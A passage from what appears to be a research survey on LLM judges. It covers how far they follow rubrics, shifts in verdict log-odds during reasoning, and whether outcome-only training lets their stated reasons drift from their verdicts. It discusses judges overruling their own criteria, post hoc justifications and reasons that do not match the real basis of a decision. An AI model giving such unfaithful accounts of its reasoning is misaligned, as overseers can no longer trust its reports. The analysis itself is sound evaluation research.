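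The filter may not explain all of the shortfall. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% without a rubric in Zhang and colleagues' run. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on the same pairs with a nearly identical prompt and got 56.1%. The 16-point gap must come from some difference in how the two groups ran the model or read its verdicts.

Moving from no rubric to a self-written one also changes the judging procedure. In Zhang and colleagues' published prompts, the judge without a rubric compares the responses in its own words, while the judge with a rubric must mark both responses on every criterion and may consider length or formatting only if a criterion mentions them. DeepSeek's first 19 points could come partly from this stricter procedure. Comparing self-written with human-written rubrics is cleaner because only the criteria change.

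### How many verdicts changed

Let $a$ be a judge's accuracy with one rubric, $b$ its accuracy with another, and $x$ the share of pairs it gets right both times. It then gets $a-x$ of the pairs right only with the first rubric and $b-x$ only with the second. With two responses to choose from, those are exactly the pairs on which its verdict changed, so the share of changed verdicts is

$$c=(a-x)+(b-x)=a+b-2x.$$

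The overlap $x$ can't exceed the smaller of the two accuracies. It also can't be less than $a+b-1$, because two sets that together cover more than 100% of the pairs must overlap, and it can't be negative. Putting these limits into the formula gives

$$|a-b|\;\le\; c\;\le\;\min(a+b,\;2-a-b).$$

This assumes that the judge always picks one of the two responses. The table applies it to both judges.

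| Judge | Change of rubric | Accuracy | Fewest verdicts changed | Most verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | None to self-written | 38.8% → 57.8% | 19.0% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Self-written to human-written | 57.8% → 84.9% | 27.1% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | None to self-written | 51.5% → 54.6% | 3.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Self-written to human-written | 54.6% → 82.9% | 28.3% | 62.5% |

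GPT-5.1's own rubric raised its accuracy by only 3.1 points. A gain this small doesn't show that a judge ignored its rubric, because the rubric could have changed nearly every verdict and corrected only slightly more than it made wrong.

Sun and colleagues compared human-written rubrics with criteria that their own method had learned from preference data. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, marked the responses both times and reached 83.1% accuracy with the human-written rubrics and 82.8% with the learned criteria. Those accuracies are consistent with anywhere from 0.3% to 34.1% of the verdicts differing. The judge was right only with the human-written rubrics on 155 pairs and only with the learned criteria on 152, so 26.8% of the verdicts differed. If its successes under the two had been unrelated, about 28% would have differed. Some of the difference may not come from the criteria,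 because the learned method also combines the marks with fixed weights.

At least 27% of DeepSeek's verdicts changed when only the criteria did, and nearly all of that net change was towards the human label. Rerunning a judge may change many verdicts, but it is very unlikely to move 27% of them in the same direction. DeepSeek therefore follows supplied criteria to a considerable extent. Bagaria and colleagues got much weaker results when they reversed single criteria for a smaller, older judge.

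A rubric's effect can also differ between types of task, which total accuracy doesn't show. DeepSeek's self-written rubrics raised its accuracy on chat pairs from 26.5% to 61.3%, so at least 34.8% of those verdicts changed. With the same rubrics, its accuracy barely changed on science and mathematics, from 56.0% to 55.6%, and fell slightly on safety, from 33.8% to 31.3%. The human-written rubrics raised its safety accuracy to 95.0%.

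### Poor rubrics and unused rubrics

A judge that does badly with its own rubric may have written a poor one and followed it, or it may have largely ignored the rubric. Several of the cases that Zhang and colleagues print are plainly examples of a judge following a poor rubric. In one, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. One response asked for the rate, while the other assumed 3% and calculated a figure. The annotators' rubric required a response to notice the missing information. The model's rubric required valid arithmetic under the assumed rate, and the judge accordingly chose the response with the figure. An edit test would count this as a success, although the verdict was wrong.

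The safety results have a similar explanation. For a request for sexualized content about a real person, the model's rubric scored the response on whether it included the details the user wanted, and no criterion rewarded a refusal. A judge that follows such a rubric will choose the response that complies.

Having a different judge apply the same rubric can separate the two problems. Zhang and colleagues did this on 100 of their pairs, using two people and Gemini as judges.

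| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People who used Gemini's rubrics were right in only 61% of cases, so the rubrics were poor, whatever Gemini did with them. It is harder to tell whether Gemini used them. Gemini's own accuracy was 54%, so by the same limits as before, it could have disagreed with the people on anywhere from 7 to 85 of the 100 pairs. It may have applied its rubrics much as people did, or done something else entirely. Comparing their verdicts pair by pair would settle this. For the human-written rubrics, the range is only 9 to 25 pairs, so Gemini must have agreed with the people on at least 75.

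Sun and colleagues' results on easier material make it less likely that judges ignore their own rubrics. On the easy part of RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, GPT-OSS-120B was right 93.9% of the time without a rubric and 79.2% with one it had written itself. Its accuracy would not have fallen by 14.7 points if it had ignored the rubric. The extra step of marking every criterion might have caused some of the drop, but we would also expect a judge to lose accuracy if it relied on criteria that missed what mattered.

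Length may make self-written rubrics worse. Zhang and colleagues' judges wrote rubrics with 15.4 criteria on average when using OpenRubric, one of the study's rubric-writing prompts, while most human-written rubrics had four to six. The OpenRubric rubrics covered 47.5% of the annotators' criteria, and 72.6% of their own criteria matched none of the annotators'. Even if a long rubric includes the decisive criterion, a judge that counts criteria equally may let a dozen minor ones outweigh it. Sampling more self-written rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with thirty-two.

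Zhang and colleagues also deleted criteria at random from the human-written rubrics. Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two criteria left and 85.3% with up to eight, so at least 9.9% of its verdicts depended on criteria beyond the two that were kept. The same judge was right 58.0% of the time with a complete self-written rubric, much less often than with two human-written criteria.

### A good rubric that the judge overrules

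With human-written rubrics, the judges still got about one pair in six wrong. In some of these cases, the judge marked a response down on a required criterion and chose it anyway. One prompt concerned a program that places planets in 3D space, and the rubric required a complete replacement for one of the program's functions. Response A supplied the whole function, while Response B contained only a patch and a separate suggestion. The judge wrote that B failed the requirement, but picked it for its better diagnosis and explanation.

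The judge's verdict was inconsistent with its own marks. It had read and correctly applied the criterion, but a quality outside that criterion decided the outcome. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case with a Python task, in which the judge rated the two responses equally on the first six criteria and A slightly higher on the seventh, but chose B.

Some of the other failures are less clear. In one, a rubric required a story to name a real professional quarterback and to use screenplay format. The judge found that both responses failed the first requirement and chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues criticize the judge for changing the rubric's priorities, but counting the criteria met is a natural method when they have no weights. In another, both responses met every criterion. The judge had to name a winner, so it added its own consideration, that one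 response fitted better with healthy drinking habits. A faithful judge would also have had to go beyond that rubric.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a judge's verdict goes against its marks. The gap between people and Gemini with human-written rubrics, 92% against 83%, gives a rough idea of the total effect of poor execution. It includes both cases where Gemini marked a criterion wrongly and cases where it marked correctly but chose the other response. The margin of error is wide because the sample has only 100 pairs.

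### Principles that had already led to the right verdict

Liu and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind before designing DeepSeek-GRM's training. They tested two untrained models without principles, with principles the model had written itself, and with filtered principles. To make the filtered set, they had GPT-4o write principles and score the responses four times for each case, then kept the principles from runs whose scores matched the label. Chat Hard is a set of difficult chat comparisons, and IFEval tests whether responses follow instructions.

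| Model | Test | No principles | Self-written principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat Hard | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | IFEval | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Chat Hard | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | IFEval | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help and that filtered ones help significantly. The first claim holds in three of the four rows, but Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard from its own principles. Filtered principles beat no principles in every row, by 1.2 to 8.9 points.

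Those gains are smaller than they look, given how the filter worked. It used the correct answer to each case to choose the principles for that same case. GPT-4o then received principles that had come from a run in which GPT-4o itself was right. If its principles had determined its verdicts, it should have been right again nearly every time. Its accuracy would have risen to roughly the share of cases in which at least one of the four runs was right. On IFEval, that share would be

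$$1-(1-0.56)^4\approx 96\%$$

if every run had an independent 56% chance of success. Real runs on the same case tend to agree, so the true share must be lower, but it would have to be very close to 57.5% for the principles to explain GPT-4o's verdicts fully. A more likely reading is that when its runs differed, much of the difference arose after it had written the principles. This fits the example from DeepSeek-GRM in which three runs gave correctness the same weight and still scored the responses differently.

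Gemma's extra gain on Chat Hard has another possible source. Its filtered principles came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so they may have been better even without the filter.

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-GRM without principle generation. Its average score over four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5 with a single run, and from 70.6 to 68.0 with eight votes. Writing principles therefore seems to help the trained judge. But this test, like the test of RM-R1's rubric prompt, may compare two separately trained judges.

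### When something else in the prompt does the same work

Removing a rubric can also have little effect because the judge has another source for the same standard. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The six judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They marked the same answers with the full mark scheme, then with only the official answer, and finally with neither.

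Lin measured agreement between the judges using the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. It was 0.880 with the full scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria barely changed agreement. Without the official answer, it dropped to 0.628, and the judges scored more generously.

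The judges did not need the criteria, but they may still have used them when they had them. An official answer and the criteria for marking it normally lead to the same grade, so either is enough to reach it. Deleting one of several criteria that all favour the same response raises the same problem. To find out which source the judges relied on, an experimenter would have to make the two conflict, for instance by changing what the criteria give credit for while keeping the official answer the same.

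Without any guidance, the judges still gave different answers as wide a range of scores as before on a mathematics question and a civics question, both of which Lin says a judge can work out for itself. The range shrank to about a third of its former width on questions where the judge could only check an answer against the official one. These results, like those on CRUXEval, suggest that a judge has less need of a mark scheme when it can solve the problem.

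Lin's result covers only a few questions and includes no human markers. After the criteria were removed, each condition had only one marking run. Three of the twelve questions were essays without an official answer, so removing the criteria removed their whole marking scheme. Even with the full scheme, the judges gave nearly the same mark to every essay. Agreement between judges could also stay the same if they all changed their grades in the same way.

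In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, by contrast, changing what the rubric asked for reversed almost every verdict on good work. The judges graded reports on security weaknesses in twelve invented cloud systems. Of the 72 reports, 24 were correct and 48 each contained one planted flaw. One rubric had six yes-or-no checks per system, written by a person who knew the planted flaws. The other had twelve checks per system, written by Claude Opus 5.5 from a list of each system's contents. A report passed only if it met every check.

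| How Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the checks | Correct reports passed, human-written checks | Correct reports passed, model-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answered each one yes or no | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Read them as one paragraph and gave a verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Scored each one from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report. The model-written one also failed correct reports because it required things the task didn't, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Only 20.8% of correct reports passed even its first four checks, so the number of checks wasn't the main reason they failed.

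The middle row matters most for the edit test. When the judge answers each check separately, the rule that all must pass determines the verdict. When it read the checks as a paragraph, it could pass a report that failed a minor check, but it still passed only 4.2% of the correct reports. The criteria themselves therefore drove those verdicts.

One condition comes close to testing a judge with a self-written rubric. Opus 5.5 passed all 24 correct reports without a rubric, but at most one when given checks Opus had written. Its own criteria led it to reject reports it would otherwise have accepted, which is hard to explain as post hoc justification. But Opus had written the checks in a separate session, without seeing the reports, and received them as instructions. A judge that has just read two responses and formed a preference might treat its criteria differently.

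Results were less clear on a second dataset, RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries that human annotators had checked for invented content. Without a rubric, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the responses that were faithful to their sources. With ten model-written checks, it passed 41.2% when it had to answer each one and 75.0% when it read the same text as a paragraph. Most of the effect came from the rule that a single "no" fails the response. When the judge was free to decide, it mostly kept its earlier verdicts, possibly because it ignored the checks or because it reasonably treated a borderline inference as too minor to fail an answer.

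Asking a model to improve a rubric didn't repair it. When Opus revised the human-written checks for four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one series and 11.1% in another, mainly because Opus added demands for advice on how to fix the weaknesses. When Opus instead revised a model-written rubric once after seeing 36 reports with their correct verdicts, the share rose from 5.6% to between 80.6% and 83.3%.

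### Learning criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues use far more labels, starting with about 36,600 pairs of responses with human preferences. They argue that self-written rubrics do badly because models describe what a good response looks like, when the judge needs criteria that separate two similar ones. In their method, GPT-OSS-120B reads a pair, knowing which response people preferred, and proposes criteria that the preferred one meets better. The method collects about a thousand of these criteria and learns which to use for which prompts and how much weight to give each. It then finds pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right, has the model write convincing but inferior responses to the same prompts, and adds criteria that distinguish these from better ones.

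To judge a new pair, the method selects six criteria from the prompt alone. The judge says whether each response meets each criterion and which response does better on it. A program combines these marks:

$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i.$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to prompt $x$, $w_i$ is its general weight, and $z_i$ is positive if the judge's marks on that criterion favour the first response. The first response wins if $F$ is above zero.

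On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B was right 55.2% of the time without a rubric, 59.0% with its own rubric, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with human-written ones. The learned criteria also worked for four other judges, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with no further training. So models that do badly with their own rubrics can apply good criteria well, and the poor quality of self-written rubrics explains much of the gap.

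The weights also explain much of the difference in accuracy. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, only about five points above the self-written rubrics. Replacing the criteria with ones that merely described good responses lowered accuracy less, to 73.5%. A rubric with sensible criteria can evidently still fail if its weights don't reflect which ones matter most. An edit test that changes only the wording of criteria would miss this.

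The learned criteria may also be less sensible than their accuracy suggests. Using a single criterion per prompt still gave 81.5% accuracy, on pairs that Zhang and colleagues had chosen partly because their prompts had several requirements. Coding and science make up almost half of the benchmark, but criteria about those subjects were selected only 34 times out of some 45,700. The method still got 83.4% of the coding pairs right, almost entirely with criteria about other things. It may have learned patterns in annotators' preferences, because its training data came from HelpSteer3, also a source of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the benchmark, but that wouldn't remove habits that the annotators shared.

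One of the method's errors shows what such criteria can miss. A student asked for help polishing a personal statement. One response returned a revised statement, and the other offered four suggestions. The learned criteria rewarded clear bullet points and coherence, so the judge preferred the suggestions. When given the human-written rubric, which required a revised text, the same judge correctly chose the first response.

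## Reading the judge's preference before the verdict is written

Flip rates and accuracy are based on the judge's final verdict, so they can't show whether the judge leaned towards one response from the start or came to prefer it by working through the criteria. An experimenter can investigate this by interrupting the judge partway and measuring which response it would choose at that point.

Let $C$ be everything the judge has in front of it so far: the prompt, the responses and the part of the rationale it has already produced. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

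$$D(C)=\log\frac{p(A\mid C)}{p(B\mid C)}.$$

A value of 0 means both verdicts are equally likely, and a positive value favours A. If A and B are the only options, a value of 2 means an 88% chance of choosing A, and 4 means 98%. Log-odds show changes in a confident judge's preference more clearly than percentages, which bunch up near 0 and 100.

To measure the judge's preference before the verdict, the experimenter cuts the rationale off, adds the words that normally introduce the verdict, and records the probability of each label. Repeating this at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on through the rationale shows how the preference develops. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupts models in the same way, but samples an answer after each reasoning step instead of recording probabilities.

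Interrupting the judge to read its preference can distort the result. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs on which a judge would not have started its answer with a verdict. When they forced an immediate choice, swapping the order of the responses changed it in 89.7% of pairs, compared with 47.5% after the judge had written its answer. The 95% interval for the difference is 36.5 to 46.7 percentage points. An early reading may therefore mostly record which response came first, so experimenters need to average over both orders. A reading at the end adds little because the rationale has already determined the verdict, as *Cherry-pick Override* notes.

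### Replaying the reasoning under the original rubric

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, took such readings from LatentGRM-8B, a judge whose reasoning consists of numbers instead of words. At each step, where an ordinary judge picks one word and continues from it, LatentGRM averages the numerical representations of its ten most likely words, weighted by probability and with some random noise, and continues from that average. On chat comparisons, about 74 of these steps replace a written evaluation of about 660 words and word fragments. The judge learned by imitating compressed versions of written evaluations, so it was not trained on outcomes alone. Another model wrote the rubrics from the request alone.

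The experiment used 398 pairs of responses from RewardBench, with three rubrics for each pair. The baseline was the original rubric, the second paraphrased one criterion, and the third changed that criterion to favour a particular response. One request was "Who created the Superman cartoon character?", and the two responses were a single sentence and a short paragraph. The original criterion specified a concise answer, the paraphrase a brief one, and the changed version "thorough and enriching details". GLM-5.2, a language model, wrote the edits and checked them in a separate call. Its input included neither the human labels nor the judge's output.

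By the end of the reasoning, the changed criterion had shifted the log-odds by an average of 4.58 towards the response it favoured, enough to raise an undecided judge's probability of choosing that response from 50% to 99%. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the verdict flipped, and a judge that started at log-odds of −8 would still choose the other response after such a shift. They draw 95% intervals around their curves but don't give the limits as numbers.

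The changed criterion had some effect before the reasoning began, but its effect became much larger than the paraphrase's only in the second half of the reasoning. This suggests that the judge's response to the criterion's meaning developed largely during the reasoning. The timing may also be partly due to the format of the written evaluations that LatentGRM imitates. They go through every criterion for Response A and then every criterion for Response B, so the judge may have little to compare halfway through.

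In an ordinary rubric edit, the new criterion is still in the prompt when the judge gives its verdict. The judge could respond to it directly and make no use of its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues removed this possibility in a second experiment. They put the baseline rubric back in the prompt, then replayed the hidden reasoning that the judge had produced under the changed one. With $R$ for the rubric in the prompt, $Z$ for the hidden reasoning, and the subscripts 0 and $c$ for the baseline and changed versions, the two effects are

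$$
\begin{aligned}
D(R_c,Z_c)-D(R_0,Z_0)&=4.58,\\
D(R_0,Z_c)-D(R_0,Z_0)&=2.75.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $D$ is the log-odds that the judge picks the response favoured by the changed criterion. The prompt is the same throughout the second line, so the reasoning must have caused the shift of 2.75. A shift of that size would raise an undecided judge's probability of picking that response from 50% to 94%. Replaying the reasoning from the paraphrased rubric had a much smaller effect.

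Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 1.83, the effect of changing the rubric in the prompt while the reasoning stays the same. The share of the criterion's influence that appears to pass through the reasoning, 60%, could depend on the order of the changes. Checking this would require an experiment that has not been run, in which the changed rubric is put in the prompt and the baseline reasoning is replayed.

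The replay also doesn't show which part of the reasoning transfers the preference. The written evaluations end with a justification that says which response is better, so the last hidden steps may contain that conclusion. Replaying them could transfer a preference even if the marks on each criterion had no influence. Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to turn the hidden steps back into text, and it scored 98.9 out of 100 at recovering the marks, against 40.2 for a version that saw only the prompt. But the hidden steps in that test were compressed from existing evaluations rather than generated by the judge. Replaying only the steps before the final justification would test the marks' influence more directly.

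A judge can also do well without any written reasoning. Yuan and colleagues trained a version that received the same rubric and gave its verdict at once. In single runs, it was more accurate on three of four sets of comparisons than the version that wrote out its evaluation, and 2.6 points less accurate on the fourth, Chat Hard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for untrained judges told to skip the explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models became less consistent, while top models held steady or improved. An early preference can evidently be accurate, and for some judges the rationale adds little accuracy.

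### Depth in the network is not time in the rationale

A language model passes each word through a stack of layers, each adding to the result of the one before. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the earliest layer at which they could change a judge's verdict. They ran the judge on a pair of answers, then ran it again with the answers swapped. They copied the internal activity at one layer from the swapped run into the original run, let the remaining layers run, and checked whether the verdict changed. The earliest layer at which this changed the verdict in most pairs is the judge's causal decision depth.

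Across the judges tested, copying activity changed the verdict at a median depth of 0.58, where 0 is the bottom of the stack and 1 is the top. This location is approximate, because the experiment tested only ten depths with 8 to 12 pairs per judge. The researchers also applied the model's final output step to each layer to see which verdict the model would give if it stopped there. That verdict first matched the final one at a median depth of 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, copying activity changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the verdict could be read. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0.

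A depth of 0.58 means 58% of the way through the model's layers, not the point in the rationale at which the judge settled on a verdict. For one of the models, which has 40 layers, that would be around layer 23, at the single position where the verdict is about to appear. If a judge had written 500 words first, each of them would already have gone through all 40 layers. Time and depth need separate measurements, as in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which estimates a model's commitment to an answer at each layer for each step of its reasoning. An appendix to *Opening LLM Judges* lists a "CoT pre-commit" fraction of about 0.80, which sounds like a measurement over time, but the paper doesn't explain it.

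The study still helps with interpreting early readings, because the gap between 0.58 and 0.91 shows that activity can determine a verdict before a simple reading can detect it. A reading near zero therefore doesn't prove that the judge has no preference. A strong reading doesn't prove that the judge is using the information either, since judges can contain information about the better answer that doesn't determine their verdicts. On a benchmark where the more polished answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activity reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features.

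### A verdict that settles before its justification

If a preference is readable before the rationale is written, that suggests the rationale is a post hoc justification. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model for which this seems especially plausible. The model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, and fills in its most confident predictions first, wherever they fall in the text. It can therefore fill in the verdict at the end before it writes the justification that precedes it.

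Devasier gave the model 500 claims from AVeriTeC, the fact-checking dataset that Somov and colleagues also used, together with the evidence for each. The model had to label each claim as supported or refuted and justify the label in about 48 words and word fragments. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

In one experiment, Devasier inserted the wrong verdict and let the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the inserted verdict. In the rest, it supported the verdict, usually with faulty logic or invented facts. He then masked words such as "true" and "refuted" in these corrupted justifications and asked for a new verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the model received justifications written by people and 86.2% when it ran normally, giving its verdict first.

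The corrupted text clearly hurt the model's performance, but the model may not have been following the text's meaning. It answered "refuted" for 85.6% of the refuting justifications and 73.4% of the supportive ones. On supported claims, it was right only 17.2% of the time. Devasier suggests that masking made the supportive justifications vague and that the model then defaulted to "refuted".

In another experiment, which is more informative about early preferences, Devasier kept the verdict blank until the model had written a set share of the justification, and tracked which verdict it would have given along the way. Accuracy fell from 86.6% with a 25% delay to 79.2% with 50% and 71.9% with 90%. The model often had the right verdict early on and abandoned it as the justification grew, which he attributes to errors in the justification. But the accuracy figures for the two kinds of claim imply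 that about 71% of the claims were false, so always answering "refuted" would have been about as accurate as the model was with the 90% delay.

Even when the judge had an early preference, the text it wrote later could overturn the verdict if the verdict was still open. In normal operation the verdict was already in place, so the same kind of text, written as a justification, could no longer change it and was post hoc in that sense. To call a rationale post hoc, an experimenter needs evidence that the final verdict doesn't depend on it, and reading the preference early can't provide that.

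Waiting doesn't always harm diffusion models. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), three diffusion models also settled a one-word answer very early on a multiple-choice task, but they were more accurate when the answer was delayed than when a word of the reasoning was delayed. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that such models can put off an uncertain answer until the reasoning has stabilized. Devasier attributes the early verdicts to the simplicity of his task, and his results come from single runs of one model.

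### Judges that write a rubric in words

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write from left to right, so they never write the verdict until the rationale is finished. In this respect, they resemble LLaDA under Devasier's longest delay more than LLaDA in normal operation. They can't fit a rationale to a verdict they have already written, but they can fit it to a preference in their internal activity. LatentGRM works in the same order, but its hidden steps can blend several words, whereas a written rationale commits the judge to one word at a time. None of the three main studies in this section tested a self-written rubric.

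Research on ordinary models that reason in text gives mixed results on how early a model's decision can be predicted. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* could predict a model's answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing that activity towards another answer changed the model's answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied a model that could act or abstain, found almost the opposite. Its classifier scored 0.64 to 0.68 at predicting the decision (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, hardly better than predicting from the input text alone. The score rose to 0.976 only at the end.

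For a judge that writes its own rubric, readings would be most informative when combined with an edit to the rubric. Suppose two judges lean towards the shorter response, B, before they write their rubrics. Both include a criterion that favours brevity, and the experimenter then reverses it. The table shows invented log-odds, with negative values favouring B.

| Judge and rubric | Before the rubric | After the rubric | After the marks |
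|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, original | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| First judge, reversed | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Second judge, original | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Second judge, reversed | −1 | −2 | −5 |

Both judges had a preference before they wrote a single criterion, but only the first judge's later preference depends on what the criterion says.

The edit can't show whether the first judge chose brevity because it already favoured B, but the steering method from *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* could test this. An experimenter would steer the judge's internal activity towards A before it writes its rubric, then check whether brevity disappears from the criteria. The result would need careful interpretation because, according to that study, the steering direction represents concepts relevant to the task rather than the answer itself. Steering might therefore change which features of the responses the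 judge detects, which would be a good reason for its criteria to change.

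## Judges trained only on whether the verdict is correct

Training a judge only on whether its verdict is correct could produce a judge that changes its preference when an experimenter reverses its brevity criterion, or one that does not. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that edits the self-written criteria of a judge trained this way, such as RM-R1 or DeepSeek-GRM. Several studies have measured how this training changes the reasons that judges write, but their results concern the quality of the reasons and are only indirect evidence of whether the judges use them.

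### Equal accuracy earns equal reward

A judge writes a rationale $r$ about an input $x$ and then gives a verdict. With $\pi$ for the judge's probabilities and $v^{*}$ for the correct verdict, its average reward on one case is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{out}}]=\sum_r \pi(r\mid x)\,\pi(v^{*}\mid x,r)=\pi(v^{*}\mid x).$$

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that when a judge is rewarded only for correct verdicts, its expected reward depends only on its overall probability of reaching the correct verdict, summed over every rationale it might write. If two judges each choose the right response 80% of the time, each receives an average reward of 0.8, whatever reasons they write.

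Training a judge only on whether its verdict is correct allows its reasons to drift away from its verdicts, but the reward formula doesn't itself cause the drift. Wang and colleagues propose that the drift occurs because checking evidence takes effort and adds little reward, so training replaces it with cues that take less effort to use. They trained one judge on outcomes alone and another on both outcomes and reasons. The two earned nearly identical outcome rewards throughout training, but the first judge's score for its reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below the second's.

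### When using the criteria pays

The argument for drift assumes that a judge is equally accurate whether or not it uses its criteria. Suppose it bases its verdict on them in a share $q$ of its attempts and is right with probability $a_c$ in those. In the rest it decides directly and is right with probability $a_d$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{out}}]=q\,a_c+(1-q)\,a_d,\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{out}}]}{dq}=a_c-a_d.$$

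With $a_c=0.80$ and $a_d=0.75$, increasing $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average reward from 0.775 to 0.780. The reward therefore favours using the criteria in proportion to how much they improve verdicts, and favours ignoring them if they make verdicts worse.

The edit test should give a different result in each case. The last column refers to the share of verdicts that follow the edit, above the paraphrase baseline.

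| Accuracy when the judge uses its criteria | What the reward favours | Predicted effect of training on the edit test |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Using them | The excess over the paraphrase rises, most of all on tasks where criteria help most |
| The same | Neither | The excess stays near its starting value or varies between training runs |
| Lower | Ignoring them | The excess falls for self-written criteria, though the judge may still follow ones that people supply |

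The last row has an exception, because a judge with poor criteria can also earn more reward by learning to write better ones. The first row is also complicated, because a judge could pass the test even if it chose its criteria to suit a response it already favoured, and the reward doesn't discourage this.

The training algorithm gives another reason to think the rationale affects the verdict. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares several attempts at the same case, so it learns nothing about correctness when every attempt reaches the same verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained their judges only on comparisons that the starting judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. The prompt and responses were the same each time, so either something the judge wrote or chance at the final step must have changed the verdict. Training then reinforces whatever text tended to come before a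 correct verdict, which could be a carefully applied criterion or a remark such as "B is more detailed".

Some evidence suggests that judges are more accurate when they write a rationale. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, which writes one, averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks. Chen, Li and colleagues trained another model on the same data to give only the answer, and it averaged 77.4%. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, RMB, where RM-R1 scored 73.0% and the answer-only model scored 65.9%. In a separate experiment, a 14-billion-parameter judge became more accurate as the limit on how much it could write was raised from 512 to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). But RM-R1 was also trained by reinforcement and the answer-only model by imitation, which could explain part of the first result. In both experiments, the rationale also included the judge's own solutions to mathematics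 and coding problems.

The rubric seems to help less. Among judges trained without imitation, adding the rubric prompt raised accuracy from 81.5% to 82.5% on difficult chat comparisons and from 89.7% to 90.8% on safety, but lowered it from 94.4% to 94.2% on reasoning. If using the criteria improves accuracy by only about one point, the reward favours their use only weakly. These figures compare separately trained judges, so they only roughly estimate $a_c-a_d$. The results for LatentGRM without a written evaluation suggest that the difference may even be negative for some judges.

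### How the written reasons change

Wang and colleagues compare a judge's reasons with those of human experts. They start from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained why they preferred a response, and use GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them to the human ones. With $S^{(k)}$ for the best total matching score in case $k$ and $H^{(k)}$ for the number of human reasons, the measure is

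$$\text{rationale consistency}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{H^{(k)}}.$$

Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't get credit for several. Remarks that don't say what is wrong, or where, get no credit. Every judge gives the same number of reasons, such as five. The best of 19 leading models scored only around 0.4. Using a different model to match the reasons hardly changed the scores.

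Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, look only at correct verdicts and check whether the judge found the decisive point. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and a judge rightly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one but gives the sympathetic reply's bulleted list as its reason. They call this spurious correctness and report how often it occurs among correct verdicts. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons agreed with them, which may help explain why it had the lowest rates of spurious correctness when it was itself tested as a judge. On two of the three benchmarks, it saw the correct verdict first and wrote the reference reasons to justify it.

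Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained the judges that are closest to the subject of the edit test. Each judge writes a rubric for the case, marks every criterion as favouring A, B or neither, and then gives a verdict. The study measures how closely the criteria agree with those in people's explanations, and how often the marks on matching criteria are right.

The next table compares the three studies. It restates the results of Lai and colleagues as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did match, so that higher is better in every row. Every row except the second uses HelpSteer3.

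| Measure | Starting judge | Outcome-only training | Training that also rewards reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: human reasons found | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| The same, on creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
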